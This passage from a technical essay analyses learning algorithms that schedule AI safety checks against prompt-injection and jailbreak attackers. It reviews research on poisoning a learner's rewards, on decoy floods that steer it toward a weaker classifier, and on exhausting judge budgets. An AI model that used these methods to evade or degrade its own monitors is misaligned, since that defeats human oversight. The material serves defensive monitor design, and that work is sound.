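A guarantee that allows extra misses on 41% of attacks is weak. Actual losses may be much smaller, because the formula counts the first m rounds of every batch as a total loss.

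Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) report in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that no bandit algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in general. They also show that low policy regret and low ordinary regret can be incompatible. In their example, a player whose last two actions match earns half a point for repeating that action and a full point for switching. After switching, the player earns nothing until the last two actions match again. Never switching is the best long-run policy and earns 500 points over 1,000 rounds, but its ordinary regret is also about 500, because switching in any single round would have earned a full point instead of half. Any strategy with low ordinary regret earns almost nothing.

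The same paper argues that such cases are unlikely when the opponent is pursuing its own interests. If both sides use learning algorithms that have low regret and change their behaviour only gradually, as Exp3 does, both also have low policy regret. However, the theorem considers only what would happen if a player had behaved differently for the last m rounds, where m is much smaller than √T, or far fewer than 1,000 rounds out of a million. Drivers who learn gradually would barely react to such a short spell of heavy inspection. The police could therefore have low policy regret in this sense while earning 0.20 a day, because they can earn the 0.94 only if they keep inspecting long enough for drivers to change their habits.

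Limited memory is also a strong assumption, since human attackers can keep notes. Blocki and colleagues explain that even an attacker who sees only the latest events can remember older ones by repeating a signal to itself before the last one drops out of view. They therefore assume that the attacker forgets everything every k rounds, like a tourist who goes home after a week and is replaced by another.

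Suppose the police inspect heavily on each tourist's first day and lightly on the other six. A cautious tourist obeys on the first day, sees the patrols and obeys all week, which earns the police 0.96 a day. A bolder tourist speeds on the first day and then obeys, which earns the police 0.88 a day. If the police always inspected lightly, even the cautious tourist would notice and speed from the second day, and the police would earn only 0.31 a day. The example assumes that the tourists arrive one at a time and that the police know when each one arrives. An online service faces many overlapping attackers, so it can't check each one heavily at first unless it can recognise newcomers.

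Blocki and colleagues consider games in which payoffs can depend on recent events, as when a second privacy breach does more damage than the first. No algorithm can guarantee low regret against an attacker who never forgets. Some algorithm can if the attacker forgets every k rounds, but in general no efficient one can unless NP = RP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems widely thought to be intractable. Efficient algorithms can get close to low regret against an oblivious attacker, but they can't fully achieve it if the defender can't see the attacker's actions.

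The efficiency result applies to learners that must compete with every rule for turning recent history into an action. If each day has two possible outcomes, a seven-day memory has 128 possible histories, and with two actions there are 2^128 rules. A service choosing among ten schedules avoids this problem, but the guarantee is still far too slow to be useful. With a seven-round memory, the paper's bound on average regret after T rounds is about 26/T^(1/4), which takes about 4.7 billion rounds to fall to 0.1.

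### The reply from zero-sum games

Supporters of adversarial bandits can reply that attack and defence is mostly a zero-sum game, and that low ordinary regret is enough in such a game. Auer and colleagues show that a bandit algorithm's average reward approaches the game's value even if the algorithm doesn't know the game. The value, v, is the highest average reward that the defender can guarantee by committing to a random schedule. The proof has four steps:

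1. By definition, some schedule earns at least v on average against every possible attack.
2. Whatever T attacks the attacker sent, and however it chose them, that schedule would have earned at least vT against them in total.
3. The schedule's total is a weighted average of what the single options would have earned, so at least one single option would have earned vT or more.
4. The learner's total equals that of the best single option minus its regret R, so it is at least vT − R.

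The learner therefore averages at least v − R/T per round, which approaches v if R grows more slowly than T. This bound holds however the attacker reacts, because the argument covers every list of attacks, including lists that depend on what the learner did earlier.

For the mailbox assistant, running the judge on 84% of emails and the classifier on the rest catches about 82% of attacks of either kind. With these two options, Exp3's bound allows a regret of about 310 over 10,000 attacks, so Exp3 catches at least 79% on average. Over 100 attacks, the bound guarantees only 51%. Exp3 doesn't need the miss rates to be measured first, but someone does have to confirm the catches.

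Policy regret also matters less here. If the attacker responds as well as possible, no fixed schedule can earn more than v, so a learner that averages nearly v could have done little better with a fixed schedule. But v describes a single attempt, so the problem of repeated attempts remains.

### Running costs, false positives and deterrence

Running checks also uses a safety service's resources, and false positives annoy its users. Attackers gain nothing from either. These losses don't invalidate the argument by themselves, because they depend on which checks the service runs on harmless traffic, not on which attack somebody sends. The best attack for the attacker is therefore still the worst one for the service. If the operator subtracts the losses from the rewards, the same four steps hold with a lower v.

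Deterrence makes the game non-zero-sum. An attacker can lose time, money or an account on an attempt, and the service gains nothing from that loss. The attacker may therefore stop attacking, which benefits both sides.

Suppose that one email in 1,000 is a hidden attack, that a success costs the company $100 and earns the attacker $100, and that each attempt costs the attacker $20. The classifier misses 36% of these attacks and the judge misses 14%. Running the judge instead of the classifier costs an extra 2.5 cents per email. If the judge runs on a share q of emails, the attacker's expected profit per attempt is

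$100 × (0.36 − 0.22q) − $20 = $16 − $22q,

which falls to zero when q is about 73%. The table shows the company's costs per 1,000 emails if attackers know q and stop when attacking no longer pays.

| Policy | Attacks | Extra cost of the judge | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on every email | 1 | $0 | $36 | $36 |
| Judge on 73% of emails | 0 | $18 | $0 | $18 |
| Judge on every email | 0 | $25 | $0 | $25 |

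A learner with low ordinary regret will choose the classifier because it looks cheaper in hindsight whether or not attacks continue. Running the judge on 1,000 emails costs $25, but it prevents only $22 of damage while attacks keep arriving and nothing once they stop. With the classifier, the company pays $36 when it could pay $18.

If an attempt cost the attacker $10 instead, attacking would still be profitable when the judge ran on every email. The company would pay $39 with the judge and $36 with the classifier, so the low-regret choice would be right. The zero-sum reply is therefore strongest for public chatbots, where people can often retry for almost nothing, and much weaker where getting caught has serious consequences, as it does for hospital employees.

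### Learning which schedule to commit to

A defender can count the attacker's reactions and still learn from experience by treating each random schedule as one option. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, study repeated Stackelberg security games, in which the defender commits to a schedule p(t) in each round and the next attacker responds. Let b(t, p) be the attack that attacker t would choose against schedule p. The defender's shortfall, usually called Stackelberg regret, is

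max over p of Σ reward(p, b(t, p)) − Σ reward(p(t), b(t, p(t))).

In the formula, the sequence of attackers is fixed, but their attacks can change with the schedule. In the speeding game, always inspecting lightly has a Stackelberg regret of 740 over 1,000 days, which is the full shortfall.

The learner needs to consider only a few of the infinitely many possible schedules. The best attack for a given type of attacker changes only at certain schedules. Between those schedules, the defender's reward changes linearly, so the best schedule is at, or extremely close to, one of them or an end of the range.

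Suppose the mailbox assistant faces some attackers who value both kinds of attack equally and others who value tool misuse twice as much. The first type switches attacks when the judge's share of emails passes 84%, and the second when it passes 56%. That leaves four candidate schedules.

| Share of emails that go to the judge | Loss per attack, equal values | Loss per attack, tool misuse worth double |
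|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 56% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 84% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The 84% schedule is best if at least about two thirds of attackers are of the first type, and the 56% schedule is best otherwise. A learner can find out which case applies by running Exp3 or a similar algorithm over the four schedules.

This differs from running Exp3 over the checks because attackers have time to respond to each schedule. If the police drew "always heavy" on 20% of days and "always light" on the rest, and announced the draw each morning, drivers would obey on the heavy days and speed on the others. The police would earn 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.30 a day. They earn 0.94 only if drivers know the odds but don't know the day's draw when they decide whether to speed.

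### What the learner has to know

With n possible targets and k types of attacker, the regret of Balcan and colleagues' algorithm grows at most as √(T n² k log nk) if the defender finds out each attacker's type afterwards. If the defender finds out only which target the attacker chose, the bound is T^(2/3) × nk × log^(1/3)(nk), and the algorithm occasionally tries schedules that help it tell the types apart. For the mailbox assistant, a 70% schedule would do this, because the first type of attacker would send hidden attacks and the second would attempt tool misuse. The service would still have to identify attacks that got through.

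The impossibility result for policy regret doesn't apply to these bounds because each attacker responds only to the current schedule. The bounds also require the defender to know the possible attacker types in advance. Without any restriction on types, the paper constructs a sequence in which each new attacker does no harm only if the schedule lies in one half of the range that prevented harm from the previous attacker. The defender has to guess which half and is wrong half the time. A single schedule would have prevented harm from all the attackers, so the regret is at least T/2.

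The assumption that attackers observe the schedule perfectly is the hardest to meet. An attacker needs many attempts to tell that a service runs its judge on 84% of emails and not 56%, so a round may have to last days or weeks. Balcan and colleagues suggest an algorithm that keeps one schedule for about √T rounds at a time, which gives attackers time to learn it.

When rounds are long, the learner has few chances to learn. With four schedules and 100 weekly rounds, Exp3's bound allows an average shortfall of 0.15 per attack, even after rescaling to the range of losses in the table. The largest gap between any two schedules against the same type of attacker is 0.18. The bound therefore guarantees very little after two years of learning, though the actual result could be much better.

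Some steps of the original algorithms also take exponential time. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) proposes a faster method that adds random noise to the record of past attackers and computes the best schedule for that noisy record.

Other recent papers make different assumptions about what the defender knows. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025), the defender knows every type's payoffs and can use each round's context to predict which type will come next. For an email service, the context might include the sender and format. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers whose types come from a fixed but unknown distribution. With one attacker per round and K types, the defender's regret grows at most as √(KT) if it sees the types, and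 as K√T log T if it sees only the attacker's actions. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) studies a defender who knows neither the payoffs nor the distribution, which is closer to the position of most safety teams.

### Learning how often to audit

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to audits that cost money and can deter lying. One example is a US benefit programme that accepts only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency commits to a probability of auditing each kind of claim, pays for each audit and collects a penalty from anyone it catches lying. Applicants see the probabilities and decide whether to lie.

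A small change in these probabilities can have a large effect. In one of the paper's examples, an honest low claim gives the applicant 1, a false high claim gives 2, and the penalty for a detected lie is 4. If the agency audits high claims with probability p, the average payoff from lying is 2 − 4p, so applicants whose honest claim would be low lie when p is below 25% and tell the truth when it is above. Just above 25%, the agency's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, these applicants are indifferent, and if they all lie, the agency's payoff drops to 0.25. The best policy is therefore to audit high claims slightly more than 25% of the time.

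With m kinds of claim, about m² policies of this sort are enough to get close to the best one. Das and colleagues run Exp3 over them and move closer to the thresholds in each round. For a population of size n, the Stackelberg regret over T rounds grows at most as

n × √(T × m² × log m).

This holds even if the mix of honest claims changes unpredictably from round to round. The guarantee is also cautious, because it assumes that applicants with several equally good responses choose the one worst for the agency.

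Most of the other assumptions favour the agency. It knows the payments, the penalties and the cost of an audit. Applicants know each round's audit probabilities and respond to them correctly. An audit always reveals a lie, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so nobody would lie if an audit were certain. The paper leaves imperfect audits to future work. An LLM judge, however, misses some attacks, and a service often can't penalise the people behind the attacks it catches.

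Das and colleagues prove that an agency that knows the true mix of applicants does no better by changing its audit probabilities after seeing all the claims in a round than by using the best fixed probabilities. This holds when applicants anticipate the agency's reactions and the penalty doesn't grow proportionally faster than the payment as claims get larger.

### Attackers who stay for many rounds

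Each attacker in these models does what is best for it in the current round. An attacker who plans to keep attacking may instead accept a worse result now to influence what the defender learns. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by making the defender slower to react.

They assume that the attacker values a reward in the next round at a fraction γ of the same reward now. If the defender waits D rounds before using what it has observed, the most that the attacker can gain later by acting against its present interest is

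γ^D / (1 − γ).

If an attacker can earn at most 1 per round, a delay of 66 rounds reduces this gain to 0.01 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, the delay has to be 917 rounds. The learner must also tolerate slightly wrong responses, since the attacker may still give up as much as 0.01 in any round.

For security games against a single long-lived attacker with unknown payoffs, the resulting regret grows with the logarithm of T, plus a term that depends on the attacker's patience. This is much slower than √T growth, partly because the defender faces the same opponent throughout. But the more patient the attacker is, the longer the defender has to keep using a schedule that it has reason to change.

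## Third disputed point: whether attackers can mislead or outpace the learner

A few misleading signals can redirect a learner that quickly reorders its safety checks in response to new data. A learner that waits before acting on new data is harder for a patient attacker to manipulate, but it takes longer to notice a real change, so attackers can switch tactics before it catches up.

### Decoys under a budget

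When the full sequence of checks runs, decoys can only waste computing time. Under the mailbox assistant's 1,500 ms budget, they can also let attacks through, because the judge doesn't run if decoys push it down the order.

In this example, the service again has no keyword rules and runs either the classifier or the judge on each email, and 100,000 emails normally include 100 hidden attacks and 20 tool-misuse attacks. At the miss rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, the classifier would catch 64 hidden attacks and all 20 tool-misuse attacks, for a total of 84. The judge would catch about 86 hidden attacks and 16 tool-misuse attacks, for a total of about 102. A learner that compares confirmed detections per email will therefore learn to choose the judge, which catches about 18 more.

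Now an attacker adds decoys, which are attacks that they expect the service to catch. The classifier overtakes the judge when

number of decoys > judge's lead / (classifier's chance of catching a decoy − judge's chance).

If the decoys are ordinary tool-misuse attacks, the classifier catches all of them and the judge catches 79%, so the attacker needs about 85 decoys (17.8/0.21) per 100,000 emails. If the attacker finds decoys that the classifier always catches and the judge always misses, 18 are enough. Once the learner switches to the classifier, 36 of the 100 hidden attacks get through instead of 14.

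Every detection in this log is genuine. With the decoys included, the classifier catches more attacks than the judge, so a learner that prefers the classifier has low regret. An adversarial bandit algorithm such as Exp3 would also switch to the classifier, because its guarantee is about total catches and each decoy counts as a catch.

The remedy is to change what the learner counts. If the service counted at most one detection per sender, the attacker would need 85 senders instead of one. The service could also keep a separate detection rate for each kind of attack and combine the rates using fixed weights, so that many detections of tool misuse couldn't change how much hidden attacks count. That would stop these decoys, but someone would have to classify the detections and choose the weights.

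### When the recorded rewards are false

An attacker who can falsify the learner's data needs much less effort. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees the true reward after each choice and can change it before the learner sees it. The attacker's goal is to make the learner nearly always pick a particular inferior option.

The attacker leaves the target option's rewards unchanged. Whenever the learner picks another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's. The learner then seldom picks the other options, so the attacker seldom has to act, and the total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Jun and colleagues prove this for UCB and for epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average but sometimes explores at random.

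In a simulation with two options, an attacker made an epsilon-greedy learner pick the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with six rounds without the attack. The attacker therefore had to interfere in only about six rounds. A UCB learner under attack picked the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack.

The danger to a safety service is smaller than these results imply, for two reasons. First, the attacker in these results can lower a reward by any amount, and the attack on UCB relies on large reductions near the start. When a reward is one point for a detection, the attacker can only erase that point. Second, the attacker needs access to the learner's data. Jun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get this access where a distributed system matches rewards to choices or passes them to the module that updates the learner.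 A service that takes rewards from user reports or appeals, though, gives outsiders an easier way to influence them.

An attacker who can only send emails has to raise the classifier's record rather than lower the judge's. Jun and colleagues note that raising the target's rewards is inefficient, because the learner picks the target in nearly every round and the attacker has to keep raising them. In the mailbox example, 85 decoys per 100,000 emails add up to 8,500 over ten million. If the learner uses a sliding window, the effect fades soon after the decoys stop.

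### Learners that tolerate some corruption

In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) look for algorithms whose performance declines gradually as false data increases. They measure the total corruption, C, by adding up the largest change to any option's reward in each round. Their examples include click fraud, where a bot repeatedly triggers an advertisement without clicking on it so that the advertisement looks unpopular.

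Standard algorithms are vulnerable because they base most of their decisions on a short initial phase. One such algorithm tries the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse. A few false results at the start can make it drop the best option.

The remedy is to run several copies of the algorithm at different speeds. In each round, the learner picks one copy at random, choosing slow copies less often. A copy that gets one round in 100 receives, on average, only one of every 100 false results. The fast copies provide an early answer, which the slow copies can overrule by removing options from the fast copies' lists. The learner doesn't need to know C, and its regret grows in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that does as well as possible on uncorrupted data can't avoid some growth of this kind.

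Their bound multiplies C by other factors, including one that becomes large when the best options are nearly equal. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improves on this with an algorithm that also works without knowing C. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, go further with a single algorithm that suits both fixed and adversarial rewards. If Δ(i) is the gap between the best option and option i, and L is the sum of (ln T)/Δ(i) over the other options, its regret after T rounds grows at most as

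L + √(L × C).

Zimmert and Seldin's bound, which grows with √C, is compatible with the proof that regret must grow in proportion to C because the two results measure different things. Their bound covers average performance against each fixed option, so a very good run can make up for a very bad one. The lower bound concerns the regret in a single run, which matters more to a service that runs the learner only once.

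Zimmert and Seldin's experiments also show that learners can perform badly without being given false data. In one simulated environment, all the rewards rise and fall together while the gaps between options stay fixed. UCB1 and Thompson sampling did almost as badly there as a learner that never improves. Attacks that arrive in waves could have a similar effect on detection rates, although Zimmert and Seldin designed this environment to be difficult.

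All these guarantees are weak for the mailbox assistant because detections are rare. The judge's lead is about 18 detections per 100,000 emails, a gap of 0.00018. Over ten million emails, L is about 90,000, while the traffic contains only 12,000 attacks. The bound therefore guarantees nothing even when C is zero, though the algorithm may still do well.

### Attackers who see which check ran

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the attacker chooses the false rewards before the learner's random draw. An attacker who acts after the draw can do more damage with the same amount of corruption. This could plausibly happen with the mailbox assistant, because a refusal after about 20 ms suggests that it came from the classifier, and the attacker could then decide whether to file a false report.

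Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, compare attackers who act before the learner chooses with attackers who act after. Randomising doesn't protect the learner from an attacker who acts second, because that attacker already knows the result of the draw. If the learner knows the attacker's budget C, the extra regret grows as C when the attacker acts first and as K × C when the attacker acts second, where K is the number of options. If the learner doesn't know C, the difference is much larger. Over a million rounds, an attacker who acts second can ruin the paper's algorithm with a budget on the order of 1,000. An attacker who acts first would need a budget on the order of a million to do comparable damage to an algorithm built for that case.

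The paper also draws on a result showing that faster learning on honest data makes an algorithm easier to hijack. If an algorithm has regret R on honest data, an attacker with a budget proportional to R can make it do badly in nearly every round. A fast learner seldom returns to options it has rejected, so the attacker needs to falsify only a few results.

When the learner knows C, it can protect itself by adding C/N to the margin of error of any option that has run N times. Suppose that up to 50 of the mailbox assistant's results could be false. Even with no random error, the learner would have to run the classifier and the judge more than 560,000 times each before dropping either one. Until then, it would divide the emails equally between them.

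Algorithms built for adversaries are also vulnerable. Exp3 performs well on the rewards it observes, but this helps little if those rewards are false. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can make such algorithms select the attacker's preferred option in nearly every round by poisoning the rewards.

Exp3's correction for options that seldom run makes this worse, because a false detection by a check that runs 1% of the time counts as 100 detections. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, point out that an attacker who acts after the draw can wait for these rounds and spend the whole budget on them. Their algorithm limits how much any one observation can change the estimates. If d numbers describe each of K options, its regret grows roughly as

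√(d × T × ln K) + d × C.

No algorithm can reduce the second term by more than logarithmic factors. But the learner has to know C in advance, and a service that knew how many of its records were false could probably find and remove many of them.

### Opponents who plan against the learner

An attacker can also exploit a learner without falsifying anything. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how well a player can do by planning ahead against an opponent that uses a low-regret algorithm. It compares this with what the player could get by committing to one random schedule and letting the opponent respond. Here the attacker makes that commitment, whereas in the auditing papers the defender does.

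In the following version of their main example, the planner has two moves and the learner has three. Each cell shows the planner's payoff, then the learner's.

| Planner's move | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Second | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

With any fixed schedule, the planner's average score is at most zero. If the planner plays the second move more than half the time, the learner's best response is B, and the planner loses 2 points. If the planner plays the second move less often, it can't make a net gain from C.

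But suppose the planner plays the first move for 500 rounds and the second move for the next 500, against a learner that picks the option with the best total so far. The learner picks A in the first half, because by the end of it A would have earned 5 points, B −500 and C 0. When the planner switches, A loses a point per round and soon falls below C. B gains a point per round, but it starts from −500 and doesn't catch up with C until the end. The learner therefore spends nearly all of the second half on C, which earns the planner about 990 points.

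The learner's regret is close to zero, because no single option would have earned more than about zero over the 1,000 rounds. B was the right choice in the second half, but the learner avoided it because it had done poorly in the first half. Deng and colleagues prove that the same kind of plan works against any algorithm that mostly picks the option with the best total so far, including common versions of Exp3.

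Planning gains the attacker nothing substantial beyond the benchmark in three cases:

- One side's gain is always the other's loss.
- The learner has only two options.
- The learner has low swap regret, which compares its choices with replacing one option by another wherever it was used.

In the example, the learner would have gained nearly 500 points by replacing C with B, so its swap regret is high. Deng and colleagues note that a known method can convert any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret.

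The mailbox assistant has only two options under its budget, so it is safe from this kind of plan. With more checks, the danger depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. Running costs and deterrence can make them differ, as in the example where the judge was worth running because it deterred attackers.

Finding the best plan may be difficult for an attacker. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within a fixed loss per round of the best plan, even if the planner knows exactly how the learner works. In zero-sum games, a nearly optimal plan is easy to compute, but it earns little more than the value of the game. The hardness result offers a service limited reassurance, because the number of actions in the proof's hard games grows with the length of the contest,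 whereas a service has only a handful of checks. An attacker also doesn't need the best plan to succeed.

### Flooding an alert queue

*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested how much an attacker could achieve by sending extra alerts to a team of security analysts. The researchers worked with the US Army Research Laboratory, which was considering a learned policy for managing its alert queue. Each hour, the policy decides how many extra analysts to call in, but not the order of the alerts. It learned from simulations before deployment and doesn't change during use, so the study tested a trained policy rather than one that was still learning.

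The queue normally receives about 1,919 alerts an hour, and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920. The defender can add 28,800 inspections over two weeks. The laboratory considers an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable. The simulated attacker trained against the fixed policy and knew the size of the backlog and how many extra inspections the defender had left.

| Attacker's extra alerts | Daily limit | Result over 500 simulated runs |
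|---|---|---|
| 28,800 | About 2,057 | Average wait never exceeded two hours |
| 28,800 | None | Average wait never exceeded three hours |
| 31,680 | About 2,262 | Average wait exceeded four hours 22% of the time |

An attacker with a budget no larger than the defender's couldn't push the wait to an unacceptable level. An attacker with a budget 10% larger overwhelmed the team for more than a fifth of the time. The regular analysts have almost no spare capacity, so once the extra inspections run out, additional alerts stay in the queue.

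The researchers then found an attack that needed a smaller budget. The defender can add inspections only in blocks of 60, and the training simulations assumed that attackers also sent alerts in blocks of 60. An attacker who used blocks of 30 made the defender add disproportionately many inspections and run out of extra ones early. The wait then exceeded four hours 12% of the time, even though the attacker had no advantage in budget. After the researchers retrained the policy on this attack, the wait stayed within two hours 95% of the time, and they found no other harmful attack in further searches.

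A much simpler rule also did fairly well. Whenever the backlog exceeds a chosen threshold, the rule adds enough inspections to bring it back to the threshold. Even against an attacker with no daily limit, the average wait stayed under four hours. Shah and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for this rule that holds when the attacker's budget is no larger than the defender's.

A service that reserves a fixed number of judge calls for suspicious items has a similar weakness. If it reserves 10,000 extra calls a day, an attacker can use them all up by sending 10,000 suspicious items early in the day. The simulation gave the attacker a budget for extra alerts, but extra prompts may cost a real attacker almost nothing unless the service limits how many each account can send.

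### Following a best check that changes

Out-of-date data can mislead a learner even if attackers haven't tampered with them. In the earlier example of 1,000 tool-misuse attacks followed by 1,000 hidden ones, Exp3 caught only about half because the judge's weight rose too slowly after the attacks changed.

Auer and colleagues' Exp3.S deals with this by adding one step. After the usual update, every option receives a small, equal share of the total weight:

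new weight = usual new weight + (e × α/K) × (sum of all weights).

Here e is about 2.72, K is the number of options and α is a small number, such as one divided by the number of rounds. The extra share keeps any weight from falling too far behind to recover quickly. With the same settings as before, the judge would need about 50 hidden attacks to catch up instead of 1,000, and Exp3.S would catch roughly 1,750 of the 2,000 attacks. An attacker who switched every 50 attacks or so could still limit Exp3.S to catching about half of them.

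Exp3.S has a guarantee against sequences that switch between options. Divide the rounds into S stretches and let the comparison use the best option in each. If the operator knows S in advance, the regret over T rounds is at most

2.62 × √(K × T × [S × ln(KT) + e]).

The table applies this to two options and 10,000 attacks, and generously leaves harmless emails out of the number of rounds.

| Number of stretches | Average attacks per stretch | Extra misses allowed |
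|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 1,300 |
| 2 | 5,000 | about 1,800 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 3,700 |
| 18 | 556 | about 5,000 |
| 50 | 200 | about 8,300 |

If each attack is visible to only one of the two options, choosing between them by fair coin flip misses 5,000 on average. The guarantee for Exp3.S is better than that only if attackers keep to one kind of attack for more than about 550 attacks on average. The bound in the first row is also looser than Exp3's bound for a single best option, which is about 310, because Exp3.S allows the best option to change.

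Part of this slowness comes from the proof, but even a simple comparison of detection rates needs a lot of data. Suppose one email in 1,000 is a hidden attack, there are no other attacks, and the service runs the judge on half the emails and the classifier on the other half. After 248,000 emails, the judge will have made about 107 confirmed detections and the classifier about 79. The difference is about twice its standard deviation, which is only modest evidence that the judge detects more. A service that handles 10,000 emails a day would need about 25 days to collect this much data, while an attacker can switch to another kind of attack in minutes.

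### Updating the checks instead of the order

A check can learn from far fewer examples than this because each example shows what an attack looks like, whereas a bandit learns only which check detected something.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first show in *AdaptiveGuard* why updates are necessary. They gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 100 harmful prompts in plain language, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same prompts with three kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data, its detection rates fell to 50%, 20% and 12%.

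AdaptiveGuard is a much smaller model, with 137 million parameters. It measures how far each prompt is from its training examples and treats very distant ones as possible new attacks. It then updates a small part of itself on those prompts, one at a time. The researchers tested it on ten types of jailbreak, with 50 prompts of each type set aside to measure progress. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, with a range of 2 to 38. Llama Guard took a median of four when updated the same way.

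AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85% as it learned new attacks. In another test, a single copy learned all ten attack types in turn. When it trained on all the available prompts, it caught every held-out attack of each type after learning that type.

Learning from only two updates is impressive, but the test made the learning easier than it would be in practice. Prompts of the same type share a recognisable form, so a couple of examples teach the model much of what it needs to know. The attacks also didn't change in response to the updates. And the test used only prompts that were known to be attacks and that AdaptiveGuard had correctly flagged as unusual.

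A live service would have to separate attacks from false alarms before the model learned from them. The precision and recall that Yang and colleagues report imply that AdaptiveGuard flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unusual. If one prompt in 1,000 were a new jailbreak, staff would review about 36 false alarms for every attack caught. Without that review, an attacker could teach the model to block legitimate users by sending strange but harmless prompts.

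### How quickly real attackers adapt

Studies have repeatedly found that attackers who can keep testing a detector often find inputs it misses. The contrast between the guards in *Self-Evolving Defense* and Anthropic's cascade with a probe suggests that how quickly attackers succeed depends on the system. Both results come from tests, so neither shows how often criminals change tactics against a deployed service.

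The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on November 24, 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

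These were attacks on computer systems generally, not attempts to get past a language model's checks. If attacks on chatbots and assistants follow the same pattern, existing checks should detect most of them, and operators will less often need to find an entirely new best order for the checks. But attackers who can send more for less money can also retry more often and produce more decoys. An attacker with automated tools could add 85 decoys to every 100,000 emails with very little effort.
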